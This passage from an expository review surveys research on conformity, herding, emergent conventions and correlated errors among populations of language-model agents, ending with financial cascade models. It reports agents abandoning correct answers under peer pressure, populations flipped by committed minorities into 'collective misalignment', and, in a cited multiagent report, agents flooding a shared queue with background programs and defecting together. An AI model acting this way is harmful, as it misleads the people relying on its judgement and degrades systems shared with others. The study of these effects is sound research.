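Within one family, larger models usually conform less. In BenchForm, Qwen2-7B lost 95.3 percent of its right answers when six peers answered wrongly, while Qwen2-72B lost 28.9 percent. This improvement can level off at larger sizes. Llama3.1 lost 9.2 percent at 70 billion parameters and 10.0 percent at 405 billion. Size predicts little across families, since Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are similar in size but differ in how much they conform.

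Bellina and colleagues plausibly suggest that the improvement came from larger models finding fewer of the questions hard. The larger models were still easily swayed by peers on questions at the limit of their competence. Results for the newest models are consistent with this, because they ignored implausible words but readily switched between words they might have chosen anyway. With ten peers, the average shift between such words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent deciding whether a bank is safe is more often choosing between plausible answers than making an easy judgement, such as which of two lines is longer.

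Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers also reduces conformity. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, it halved the conformity rate from 13.3 to 6.7 percent and removed most of the effect of group labels. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, it cut the share of right answers that models abandoned when their peers were unanimously wrong from 63.9 to 36.5 percent, but models also accepted fewer corrections. A model that has written an argument for a wrong answer may keep following it even when every peer is right.

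Other remedies have given mixed results. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, which halved Llama3-70B's losses to trusted peers but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5 to 45.0 percent. A prompt describing the model as an independent thinker helped both models. Cho and colleagues found that the instruction "Please be stubborn" made no difference on factual questions. Song and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers, which improved accuracy both alone and among peers, but their best configuration still averaged 60.7 percent among peers, compared with 65.6 percent alone.

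Written reasoning takes time and money, so operators often limit it or turn it off. This may make their agents more prone to herding, even though the model and the information it receives stay the same.

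## Cascades in populations of language models

Unlike the tests with scripted peers, the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues let each agent's choices influence later agents.

### The Music Lab, with people and with models

The experiment follows Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran with people and published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the participants among nine "worlds". In eight, participants saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, the independent world, they saw no counts. A second experiment used nine more worlds, and the eight with counts also listed the most downloaded songs first. In the worlds with counts, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the songs were listed by downloads.

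Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training how popular they were. Agents saw each song only as a title and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics, and recommended as many of the four as it liked. Each of the 13 models was used to simulate one independent world of 1,440 agents, plus eight "weak influence" and eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. In the weak influence worlds, agents saw recommendation counts beside the titles, which were listed in random order. In the strong influence worlds, they saw the same kind of counts, but the titles were listed from most to least recommended.

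Both of the main measures start from a song's market share, which is its fraction of all the recommendations in a world. The first measure, divergence, compares the shares p in an influenced world with the shares q in the same model's independent world:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum runs over all 48 songs, and D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. If independent agents split evenly between two songs and influenced agents split 90 to 10, D is 0.37. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average gap between a song's market shares in two of the eight influenced worlds, taken over all songs and all 28 pairs of worlds. A population can diverge far from independent judgement and still be predictable if every world moves in the same direction.

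All 13 models diverged from their independent judgement under both levels of influence. They also became much less predictable, with an average unpredictability of 0.0239 under strong influence, compared with 0.0028 for independent agents. Turning one strong-influence world into another would therefore mean moving about 57 percent of its recommendations to different songs, whereas for two independent groups of the same size it would mean moving about 7 percent.

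Average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that answer directly diverged more than reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

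### How much the first thirty agents decide

Hashemi and colleagues also asked what best predicted a song's popularity. They correlated market shares in the influenced worlds with those in the independent world, and correlated the choices of the first 30 agents in each influenced world with those of later agents. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match.

| Population | Match with independent choices, weak influence | Same, strong influence | First 30 with later agents, weak influence | Same, strong influence |
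|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents, about 4 percent of the population, almost completely determined the ranking. That ranking had little to do with the model's choices when it was shown no counts.

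For GPT-5, the high correlation with the first 30 agents is weaker evidence of copying. If all agents have similar tastes, the first 30 will resemble the rest even when nobody sees any counts. The models' independent choices were more concentrated on a few songs than people's, with an average Gini coefficient (where 0 means equal shares) of 0.45, against 0.19 for people. Shared taste can't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, because its later agents hardly followed the model's independent taste.

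### People corrected their mistakes and models mostly did not

A song that people like can recover from a bad start if enough of them discover it. Hashemi and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the first or second half of each world's sequence of choices was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, the second half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Some of the less susceptible models may have had little to correct, but it is worrying that the others showed no trend. Correction might still occur in sequences longer than 720 agents.

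An agent can't recommend a song it hasn't opened, which is one obstacle to correction. Counts can therefore influence an agent both when it chooses what to read and when it judges what it has read. When the researchers let agents open 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but the worlds still differed greatly. Unpredictability fell less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201.

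Hashemi and colleagues stress that the comparison with people is rough. The models read lyrics instead of hearing music, and they recommended songs instead of downloading them for themselves. They also had to open exactly four songs, whereas people could sample as many as they wanted. People in the first experiment saw a grid instead of a list. Only a new experiment that gives people the models' version of the task could show how much of the difference comes from the population itself.

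A preference for songs near the top of a list could make the experiment understate or overstate how much more susceptible to popularity the models are than people. In the independent world, people chose songs near the top much more often than most models did. Part of the human response to a popularity-ordered list is therefore probably a habit of starting at the top, in which case the experiment understates the difference. But displaying counts might itself make models favour the top of the list, which could make the experiment overstate it. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first to separate the effects of position and popularity. Position can't explain the results under weak influence, where each agent saw the titles in a new random order.

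### Conventions that nobody imposed

Agents sometimes benefit directly from agreeing, as when two of them need the same name for a file, whereas the songs' counts gave them no direct reason to agree. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies such situations with the naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, but it isn't told about a population or instructed to seek general agreement.

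In populations of 24 with ten letters to choose from, all the agents came to use the same letter. This took about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each for three of the four models. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. The agents converged by following a simple imitation rule. In tests with one model and two letters, an agent kept its letter 99.4 percent of the time if its first encounter succeeded and switched 97.3 percent of the time if it failed. This is a cascade but hardly herding, because agents have no private evidence that one letter is better than another.

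Some letters won far more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference at the start. In one example with the letters Q and M, agents with no memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By the third encounter, they chose it 56.3 percent of the time. This preference arose because agents responded to failure differently depending on the letter. After two failed encounters, the second with a partner who had picked M, an agent switched to M 84.8 percent of the time. In the reverse situation, it switched to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. This preference largely decides which letter the population adopts, but testing a single agent without a history would not reveal it.

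Ashery and colleagues then tested how well an established convention resists a committed minority, a group of agents that always use the alternative. Earlier laboratory experiments with people had found a tipping point at about 25 percent of the population. Among the language models, it ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent (a majority), depending on the model and on whether the committed agents promoted the letter that the model's agents tended to favour. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents.

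Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that one can't distinguish these results from data leakage, in which a model reproduces its training text. The naming game is a standard experiment, so that text may describe it. They also note that the classic game's rules mechanically favour agreement, because agents discard all other words after a match. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team points to the unexpected collective preferences and the tipping points, which are harder to explain as recitation. The objection matters most for generalising, because a model that had learned the game from papers would still form conventions when it played, but might behave differently in a task that didn't resemble the game.

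### Why a larger group can be more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies much larger groups. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers made a table of each model's probability of choosing either word for each memory, then used it to simulate populations without querying a model at every step. Running the models directly gave closely matching results. The study tested four models on eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his".

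Interaction sometimes amplified individual agents' preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes created a preference where agents had been neutral. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups settled on "her" with two models and on "his" with two others, although the individual agents of all four behaved almost identically.

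As groups grew, the same word won more consistently. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" with these probabilities:

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of settling on "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one chance events average out and the slight asymmetry in how agents react to their memories decides it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with ten agents may therefore suggest a variety of outcomes that would not occur in a deployment of a thousand.

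The song worlds stayed unpredictable even with 720 agents, and the difference from the naming game probably lies in the order in which agents act. In the naming game, all agents start without a history and form their first impressions in parallel, so a bigger group has more early events to average over. In a song world, agents act one after another, so adding agents at the end doesn't add early choices that could average out the luck of the first 30. Later agents could still correct that luck if they trusted their own judgement more. An operator who wants to know whether a large population will be predictable should therefore ask how many agents act before they can see the others.

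### The mean-field method

Flint and colleagues checked their simulations with a mean-field calculation, which replaces the many individuals an agent might meet with the population average. The method is easier to follow in an experiment where the agents have no memory. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave every agent one of two meaningless opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose again. The instructions didn't tell it to agree with anyone.

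Let m be the lead of opinion A, meaning the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B. A 52:48 split gives m = 0.04. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing A closely followed the response curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and De Marzo and colleagues call it the majority force. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If it is very large, the agent always joins the majority, however slim.

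In the mean-field calculation, every agent responds to the same m. If all of them choose according to P(m), the new lead is P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh(βm). The population stops changing when this reproduces the old lead:

m = tanh(βm)

The equation has the same form as Granovetter's F(r) = r for crowds. When the lead m is small, tanh(βm) is about βm, so each update of the population multiplies the lead by roughly β. If β is 2, a lead of 0.04 grows to 0.08, then to 0.16, and levels off with about 98 percent of agents on one side. If β is 0.5, the same lead shrinks to 0.02 and eventually disappears. The majority force β works like a reproduction number, with the same critical value of 1.

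Averages are less reliable in small populations and can be misleading when agents see different peers. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* adapts the method to networks.

### Is there a size limit on agreement?

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, most models followed the majority less strongly as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority strongly at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo cautions that such agreement is only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation and doesn't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

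This limit may not protect large populations against cascades. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the limit and attributes it to agents' difficulty in recognising a slim majority in a long list of opinions. The agents recognised a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, at every size. De Marzo and colleagues found no comparable decline when they gave models simple counting tasks, so poor counting alone may not explain the limit. Either way, a large group that fails to agree from an even start could still follow a movement that already has a clear majority. A dashboard that displays percentages might also remove the difficulty of reading a long list.

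### Populations that settle on what their members disfavour

Agents often have a preference of their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias h to the response curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose the majority force β is 2 and the agents' own preference for A, h, is 0.2. An agent facing an even split then chooses A 69 percent of the time, and a population that starts evenly split ends up with nearly everyone holding A. But solving m = tanh[2(m + 0.2)], where m is the share holding A minus the share holding B, shows that the population can also remain with about 94 percent of agents holding B. This happens if more than about 72 percent start with B, because conformity then outweighs the agents' own preference. When β is 2, a population can get stuck on B unless h exceeds 0.27, a preference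 strong enough that an agent facing an even split would choose A about 74 percent of the time.

The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, usually with 50 agents. When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on gender self-identification. When 90 percent started with biological sex classification, almost every run stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always returned to renewable energy. According to the measured curves, groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with Gemini and about 30 percent with ChatGPT.

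Temporarily adding agents that never change their position can have the same effect as a lopsided start. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, the 50 switched to that position and kept it after the 35 were removed. On the energy question, even 225 such agents produced no lasting change. In the most vulnerable cases, a group of them less than a tenth the size of the population was enough to produce one. Removing a few faulty agents after a cascade would therefore not necessarily undo it, because the remaining agents may keep reinforcing one another's position.

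"Misalignment" is a strong word for some of these results, because it refers to a group that ends up opposite to where it would have gone from an even start, even when the choice is between cats and dogs. The agents also had no memory, had no information about the topic and couldn't see their own previous opinion, so they had little besides the majority to go on. Changing the wording of the prompt could move an opinion pair across the boundary. The experiment still shows that an agent's preference when alone isn't enough to predict what a population of such agents will do.

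### A large crowd with few effective opinions

Although these agents could all in principle learn from everyone, most of the information in the population is never used if they pay attention to only a few prominent sources. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much is used.

In their model, each agent begins with an independent estimate of some unknown number, and all the estimates are equally noisy. Agents then repeatedly average the estimates of the sources they attend to. The population's final estimate is a weighted average of the original ones. If qᵢ is the weight of agent i's original estimate, the effective number of independent opinions is

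N = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

If 1,000 agents all have equal weight, N is 1,000. If two of them share all the weight equally, N is 2, and the population is no more accurate than the average of two agents.

The weights depend on how widely agents spread their attention. Each source has a score s, which combines how much an agent sees of that source with how prominent the source is in the network. The agent gives each source attention in proportion to s^(1/w), where w is the width of its attention. If there are two sources and one scores twice as high as the other, the higher-scoring source gets two thirds of the attention at a width of 1, 99.9 percent at a width of 0.1, and 52 percent at a width of 10.

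Suppose that one agent is everyone else's top source, and that this agent's own top source is a second agent. If every agent gives at least half its attention to its top source, those two agents together have at least half of the total weight. Their contribution to Σ qᵢ² is smallest when they have a quarter each, so Σ qᵢ² is at least 1/16 + 1/16. The effective number of opinions is then at most 8, whatever the size of the population. As agents give more of their attention to their top sources, the number falls towards 2.

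An agent with more contacts must have narrower attention for this guarantee to apply, because many minor sources can together make up more than half of its attention. If the top source scores twice as high as any other, the width must be below about 0.24 for an agent with ten contacts and 0.09 for one with a thousand.

Wide attention makes use of all the opinions only if links run both ways and every agent has the same number of contacts. In many agent systems, the agents exchange reports only with one coordinator. With 999 such agents, the coordinator's original estimate ends up with half of the total weight, however evenly the agents attend to their sources, and the formula gives an effective number just below 4.

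Liu and colleagues tested these ideas with small open models. In one task, each of 24 agents held a different clue, and a prominent agent confidently supported a wrong answer. When the software widened the range of sources that agents drew on, the group's accuracy rose by 64 percentage points. In a deduction game with 16 players, it rose by 61 points. The collapse disappeared when the researchers either removed the dominant wrong source or lowered the weight of sources that attracted too much attention.

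These experiments don't show how many peers a language model would attend to on its own, because the software chose which peers' messages went into each prompt. The theorem also describes simple averaging, and Liu and colleagues' proof that real agents stay close to this model holds only if agents keep some weight on their original estimates, which the agents in the group discussions did not do. Even so, an operator who shortens prompts by showing only the most prominent messages may leave a large population with very few effective opinions.

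### Does greater capability remove the problem?

In the song experiment, more capable models were less susceptible to influence. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by a published index that combines many tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. The correlation between index score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The correlation between index score and unpredictability relative to independent choices was about −0.7 in both conditions.

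This could be an effect of written reasoning more than of general capability, because the reasoning models also had higher capability scores, averaging 32 against 11 for the others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 19, diverged less under strong influence than Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 24 but answered directly. That fits the scripted-peer tests in which reasoning reduced conformity. Larger models did not reliably do better. The largest of the three Gemma models diverged furthest of all 13 models under weak influence, and its choices matched its independent taste less closely than the middle-sized Gemma's did under both levels of influence.

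Other experiments suggest that capability makes cascades stronger. In De Marzo and colleagues' first study, the more capable models could agree in larger groups. In their second, larger models within a family tended to have a stronger majority force, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports a larger contrast among agents that deliberate in turn. Small models agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors, while models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors. The paper attributes this partly to capable models' more authoritative arguments, which make dissent harder to sustain.

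These findings are compatible if a more capable model can both read the majority more accurately and form a better judgement of its own. The agents that chose between meaningless opinions had nothing to judge, so only the improvement in reading the majority could appear. The song agents had lyrics and a persona's tastes to go on, and better models relied on them more. If this is right, greater capability should help a deposit agent that can examine a bank's accounts, but it may make an agent that sees only other customers' withdrawals follow them more closely.

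Even in the song experiment, the less susceptible models did not reliably correct an early error. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that their agents could not argue with or penalise one another, and that capable models might become more susceptible again on harder tasks where agents can do so.

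## Agents that act alike without copying each other

The agents in the song worlds and the naming game influenced one another. But copies of one language model can move together without any contact, because each copy, given the same input, assigns the same probabilities to its options. If a news report about a bank leads a model to choose "withdraw" with 90 percent probability, about 900 of a thousand separate agents running on that model will withdraw after reading the report. These withdrawals would look like herding to anyone watching only the bank's balance.

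In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of the same model give the same answer. They asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as to name a city or a colour. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition, with no shared context or memory between runs, so no run could copy another. When any valid answer would do, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time on average, two different models 37 percent, and two people 14 percent.

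In another condition, participants succeeded only if their answer differed from someone else's. People gave matching answers 4 percent of the time, while copies of the same model did so 27 percent of the time. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but two copies that reason alike tend to arrive at the same one. Making the models' output more random lowered agreement, but they still agreed more often than people did. Telling agents not to do what everyone else does is therefore weak protection against joint movement, at least when they have no individual information to distinguish them.

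### What Anthropic's agents could see of each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in groups of agents working on longer tasks. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model came online at the same time to create a computer game. Eighteen of them started a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, and named it "mvp-game-loop". Copying is unlikely, since the agents started together and an agent that saw the name in use would have had reason to pick another. But the agents shared a forum and a repository, so a slower agent could have seen a faster one's branch, and only a record of what each agent had read could rule out copying.

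Better evidence comes from a writing workshop where several agents in several runs gave their first story the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission", despite having no guidance on subject matter. Agents could have read each other's work within a run, but presumably not across runs, so copying can't explain why the title recurred.

Copying is harder to rule out in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone earns less if all defect than if all cooperate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. This suggests that they decided separately, because an agent copying another's defection would have defected a round later. However, the agents could send messages, so one of them may have proposed the strategy or warned the others beforehand.

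In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. They started background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. The agents had no other means of coordinating, so they probably couldn't see and imitate one another's programs. They could still have influenced one another through the shared queue, because each agent's requests made the others' more likely to fail. An agent that responds to failure by making requests more often adds to the congestion, much as Helbing's simulated pedestrians pushed harder when they were delayed.

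Anthropic attributes these results to the low variance of individual agents, and expects agents outside the laboratory to differ more because they will have different histories and run on different models.

### Trading agents that read the same documents

Agents may also look up the same information. Song (2026) varied how much of this information trading agents had in common in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The agents used retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the agent's prompt. The overlap ratio is the fraction of retrieved documents that the agents have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

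The agents traded cryptocurrencies in a backtest that replayed past prices minute by minute. They had identical market data and fixed, cautious risk limits, and could not communicate. As the overlap ratio rose from 0 to 1, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. The agents' combined positions became more volatile and followed the market more closely, but individual profits did not systematically improve.

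Song calls this herding, but under the definition used here the agents were responding to a common cause, because they had nobody to copy. Replaying recorded prices also normally prevents one agent's sale from affecting another through the market. Identical market data alone hardly aligned the agents, as the correlation of 0.04 shows. Operators who run many agents on one model may therefore still get varied behaviour if the agents read different things.

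Whether shared information does harm depends on its accuracy. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders and saw a signal of the asset's true value. The price stayed closer to that value as more language models took part. When every agent was also given commentary claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error instead grew with the share of language models, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market.

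### How often models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies does not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

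Comparing models' shared wrong answers with random guessing overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from the answers of other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, agreement still exceeded chance. The excess was 17 percent of the largest possible among pairs whose writing was most similar in structure, and 9 percent among the least similar pairs. The correction matters more for explaining why two models agree than for predicting a mass mistake, since a tempting wrong answer can itself lead many models to the same mistake.

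Other studies report correlations between errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide perfectly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations on rough numerical estimates. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had models choose between a true and a false answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models judge which of two responses was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts.

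| Study | Whose errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Copies of one small model | about 0.9 on three of four datasets |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Different small models | about 0.6 on the same three |
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of one model | 0.68 |
| Begin and colleagues | Different models | 0.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
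| Hossain and colleagues | A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been.

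In the estimation study, the copies drew their answers independently, but each question pushed their errors in the same direction. For some models, the wording of the prompt, which differed between runs, did so too. When the researchers allowed only for the average error on each question, the remaining errors of two copies in the same run correlated at up to 0.65. When they allowed for the average error on each question within each run, the remaining errors were almost unrelated.

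If N agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent agents. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.7 even a million agents are worth fewer than 1.5. The effective number of opinions in the previous section fell because agents listened to the same sources, whereas this one falls without any listening. In a simulated prediction market, Begin and colleagues found an effective number of about 1.4 whether 5 or 40 agents took part. Those agents saw the market price, so they could have influenced one another. But the same model's errors already correlated at 0.59 in separate runs, compared with 0.70 in the market, so most of the similarity did not require contact.

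Researchers disagree about how training contributes to this similarity. Begin and colleagues attribute it to training on people's preferences between answers. In one model family, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with another reinforcement-learning method and found that the correlation fell slightly. The two studies used different methods and tasks, so preference training may make copies of one model more alike without explaining why leading models from different companies share so many errors.

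### When a more accurate shared algorithm gives worse results

Monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one applicant. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own independent reviewers or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining applicant on its ranking.

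Suppose two firms hire in turn from three applicants, one excellent and two unsuitable. Each firm's reviewer ranks the excellent applicant first 55 percent of the time, and an algorithm ranks her first 62 percent of the time. Otherwise, both the reviewers and the algorithm are equally likely to rank her second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever she is first or second on the common list, which happens 62 + 19 = 81 percent of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first firm hires her 55 percent of the time. When it doesn't hire her, the second firm's reviewer ranks her above the other remaining applicant 66 percent of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her 55 + 45 × 0.66, or about 85 percent of the time.

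The less accurate reviewers do better together because the second can correct the first's mistake. Yet each firm is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist under fairly general conditions. But the loss need not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in another hiring model and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

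Voting among models can similarly fail to correct errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

### The chance that half of all agents err together

Suppose 100 agents each make a certain mistake 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least half make it on the same occasion is about 7 × 10⁻³⁸, which is effectively zero.

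Now suppose the agents share 10 percent of their error variance. Counting an error as 1 and a correct decision as 0, each agent's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. We can model the shared part with an error rate that varies between occasions but is the same for all agents on each occasion, with each agent erring independently at that rate. The rate averages 5 percent and has a variance of 0.00475, a tenth of the total. If it follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the chance that at least half the agents err together is about 0.09 percent, or 1 in 1,150. Adding agents barely helps, since the chance is still about 0.06 percent with a thousand of them.

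Other ways of sharing 10 percent give very different answers:

| How the 100 agents' errors are linked | Chance that at least half err |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 7 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Common error rate that varies between occasions | 0.09% |
| One joint draw for all agents on a tenth of occasions, independent draws otherwise | 0.5% |
| Common bell-curve factor behind a tenth of the variance in each agent's tendency to err | under 0.0001% |

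In the second and third rows, any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, but the chance of a mass error differs more than fivefold between the two rows. In the last row, the agents share a tenth of an underlying tendency, which produces a correlation of only about 0.03 between the errors themselves.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. All 67 language models tested failed together on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a bell-curve model fitted to the pairs predicted 2.1 percent. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that the bell-curve model underestimates how often all the language models fail together.

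### How a common cause can start a cascade

A shared mistake can spread to every agent even if fewer than half make it at first, if the others copy. Suppose some of 100 agents withdraw from a sound bank by mistake, and the rest withdraw once they see that 25 have done so. If the errors are independent, the chance that 25 agents withdraw by mistake on the same occasion is about 1 in 55 billion. With the varying error rate from the example above, it is about 3 percent. The common cause then accounts for the first 25 withdrawals, and the other 75 agents copy them.

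The song worlds suggest that even a smaller shared error could spread if it came early. In the most susceptible population that Hashemi and colleagues tested, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the final ranking, so a mistake those 30 shared could have spread to the rest.

Prices can also amplify a sell-off. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market with 400 agents whose decisions followed those of real language models. A single fake headline made each agent sell its whole position at once, which crashed the market in every run without any need for copying. In other runs with no headline, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. The researchers tested the two mechanisms separately, but a crash that began with a headline would also give agents that sell on falling prices a reason to sell.

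Feedback can also weaken the initial agreement. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents made nearly the same choices on the first day because they were so alike. Whether this consensus lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. If a popular carrier becomes expensive or runs out of room, later agents have a reason to go elsewhere, whereas depositors in a bank run have more reason to withdraw as others do.

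## Runs and herding in finance, with human and AI traders

A share becomes more expensive as more people buy it, but bank depositors can withdraw a dollar for every dollar they put in, however many others are withdrawing, until the bank runs out of money. Economists therefore use different models to explain herding among shareholders and runs among depositors.

### Why a moving price can stop a cascade

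Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, applied the sequential setup of earlier cascade models to a stock market. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, describe a version in which a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Traders arrive one at a time, and each sees all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A market maker, who buys from and sells to everyone, sets the price at the share's expected value given the earlier trades.

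The price starts at 50. The first trader has a good signal, values the share at 70 and buys. The market maker infers the good signal and raises the price to 70. If the second trader also buys, the price rises to 84. Suppose the third trader has a bad signal, as Cara did in the queue. Cara adopted anyway, because adopting cost her no more than it had cost Ann and Ben. The third trader's bad signal cancels one of the two good ones, so she values the share at 70 and should sell at 84. With a good signal, she would value it at 93 and buy. Her trade therefore reveals her signal to everyone after her. A cascade never starts, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, and each trader can judge whether the share is cheap or expensive only from her own signal.

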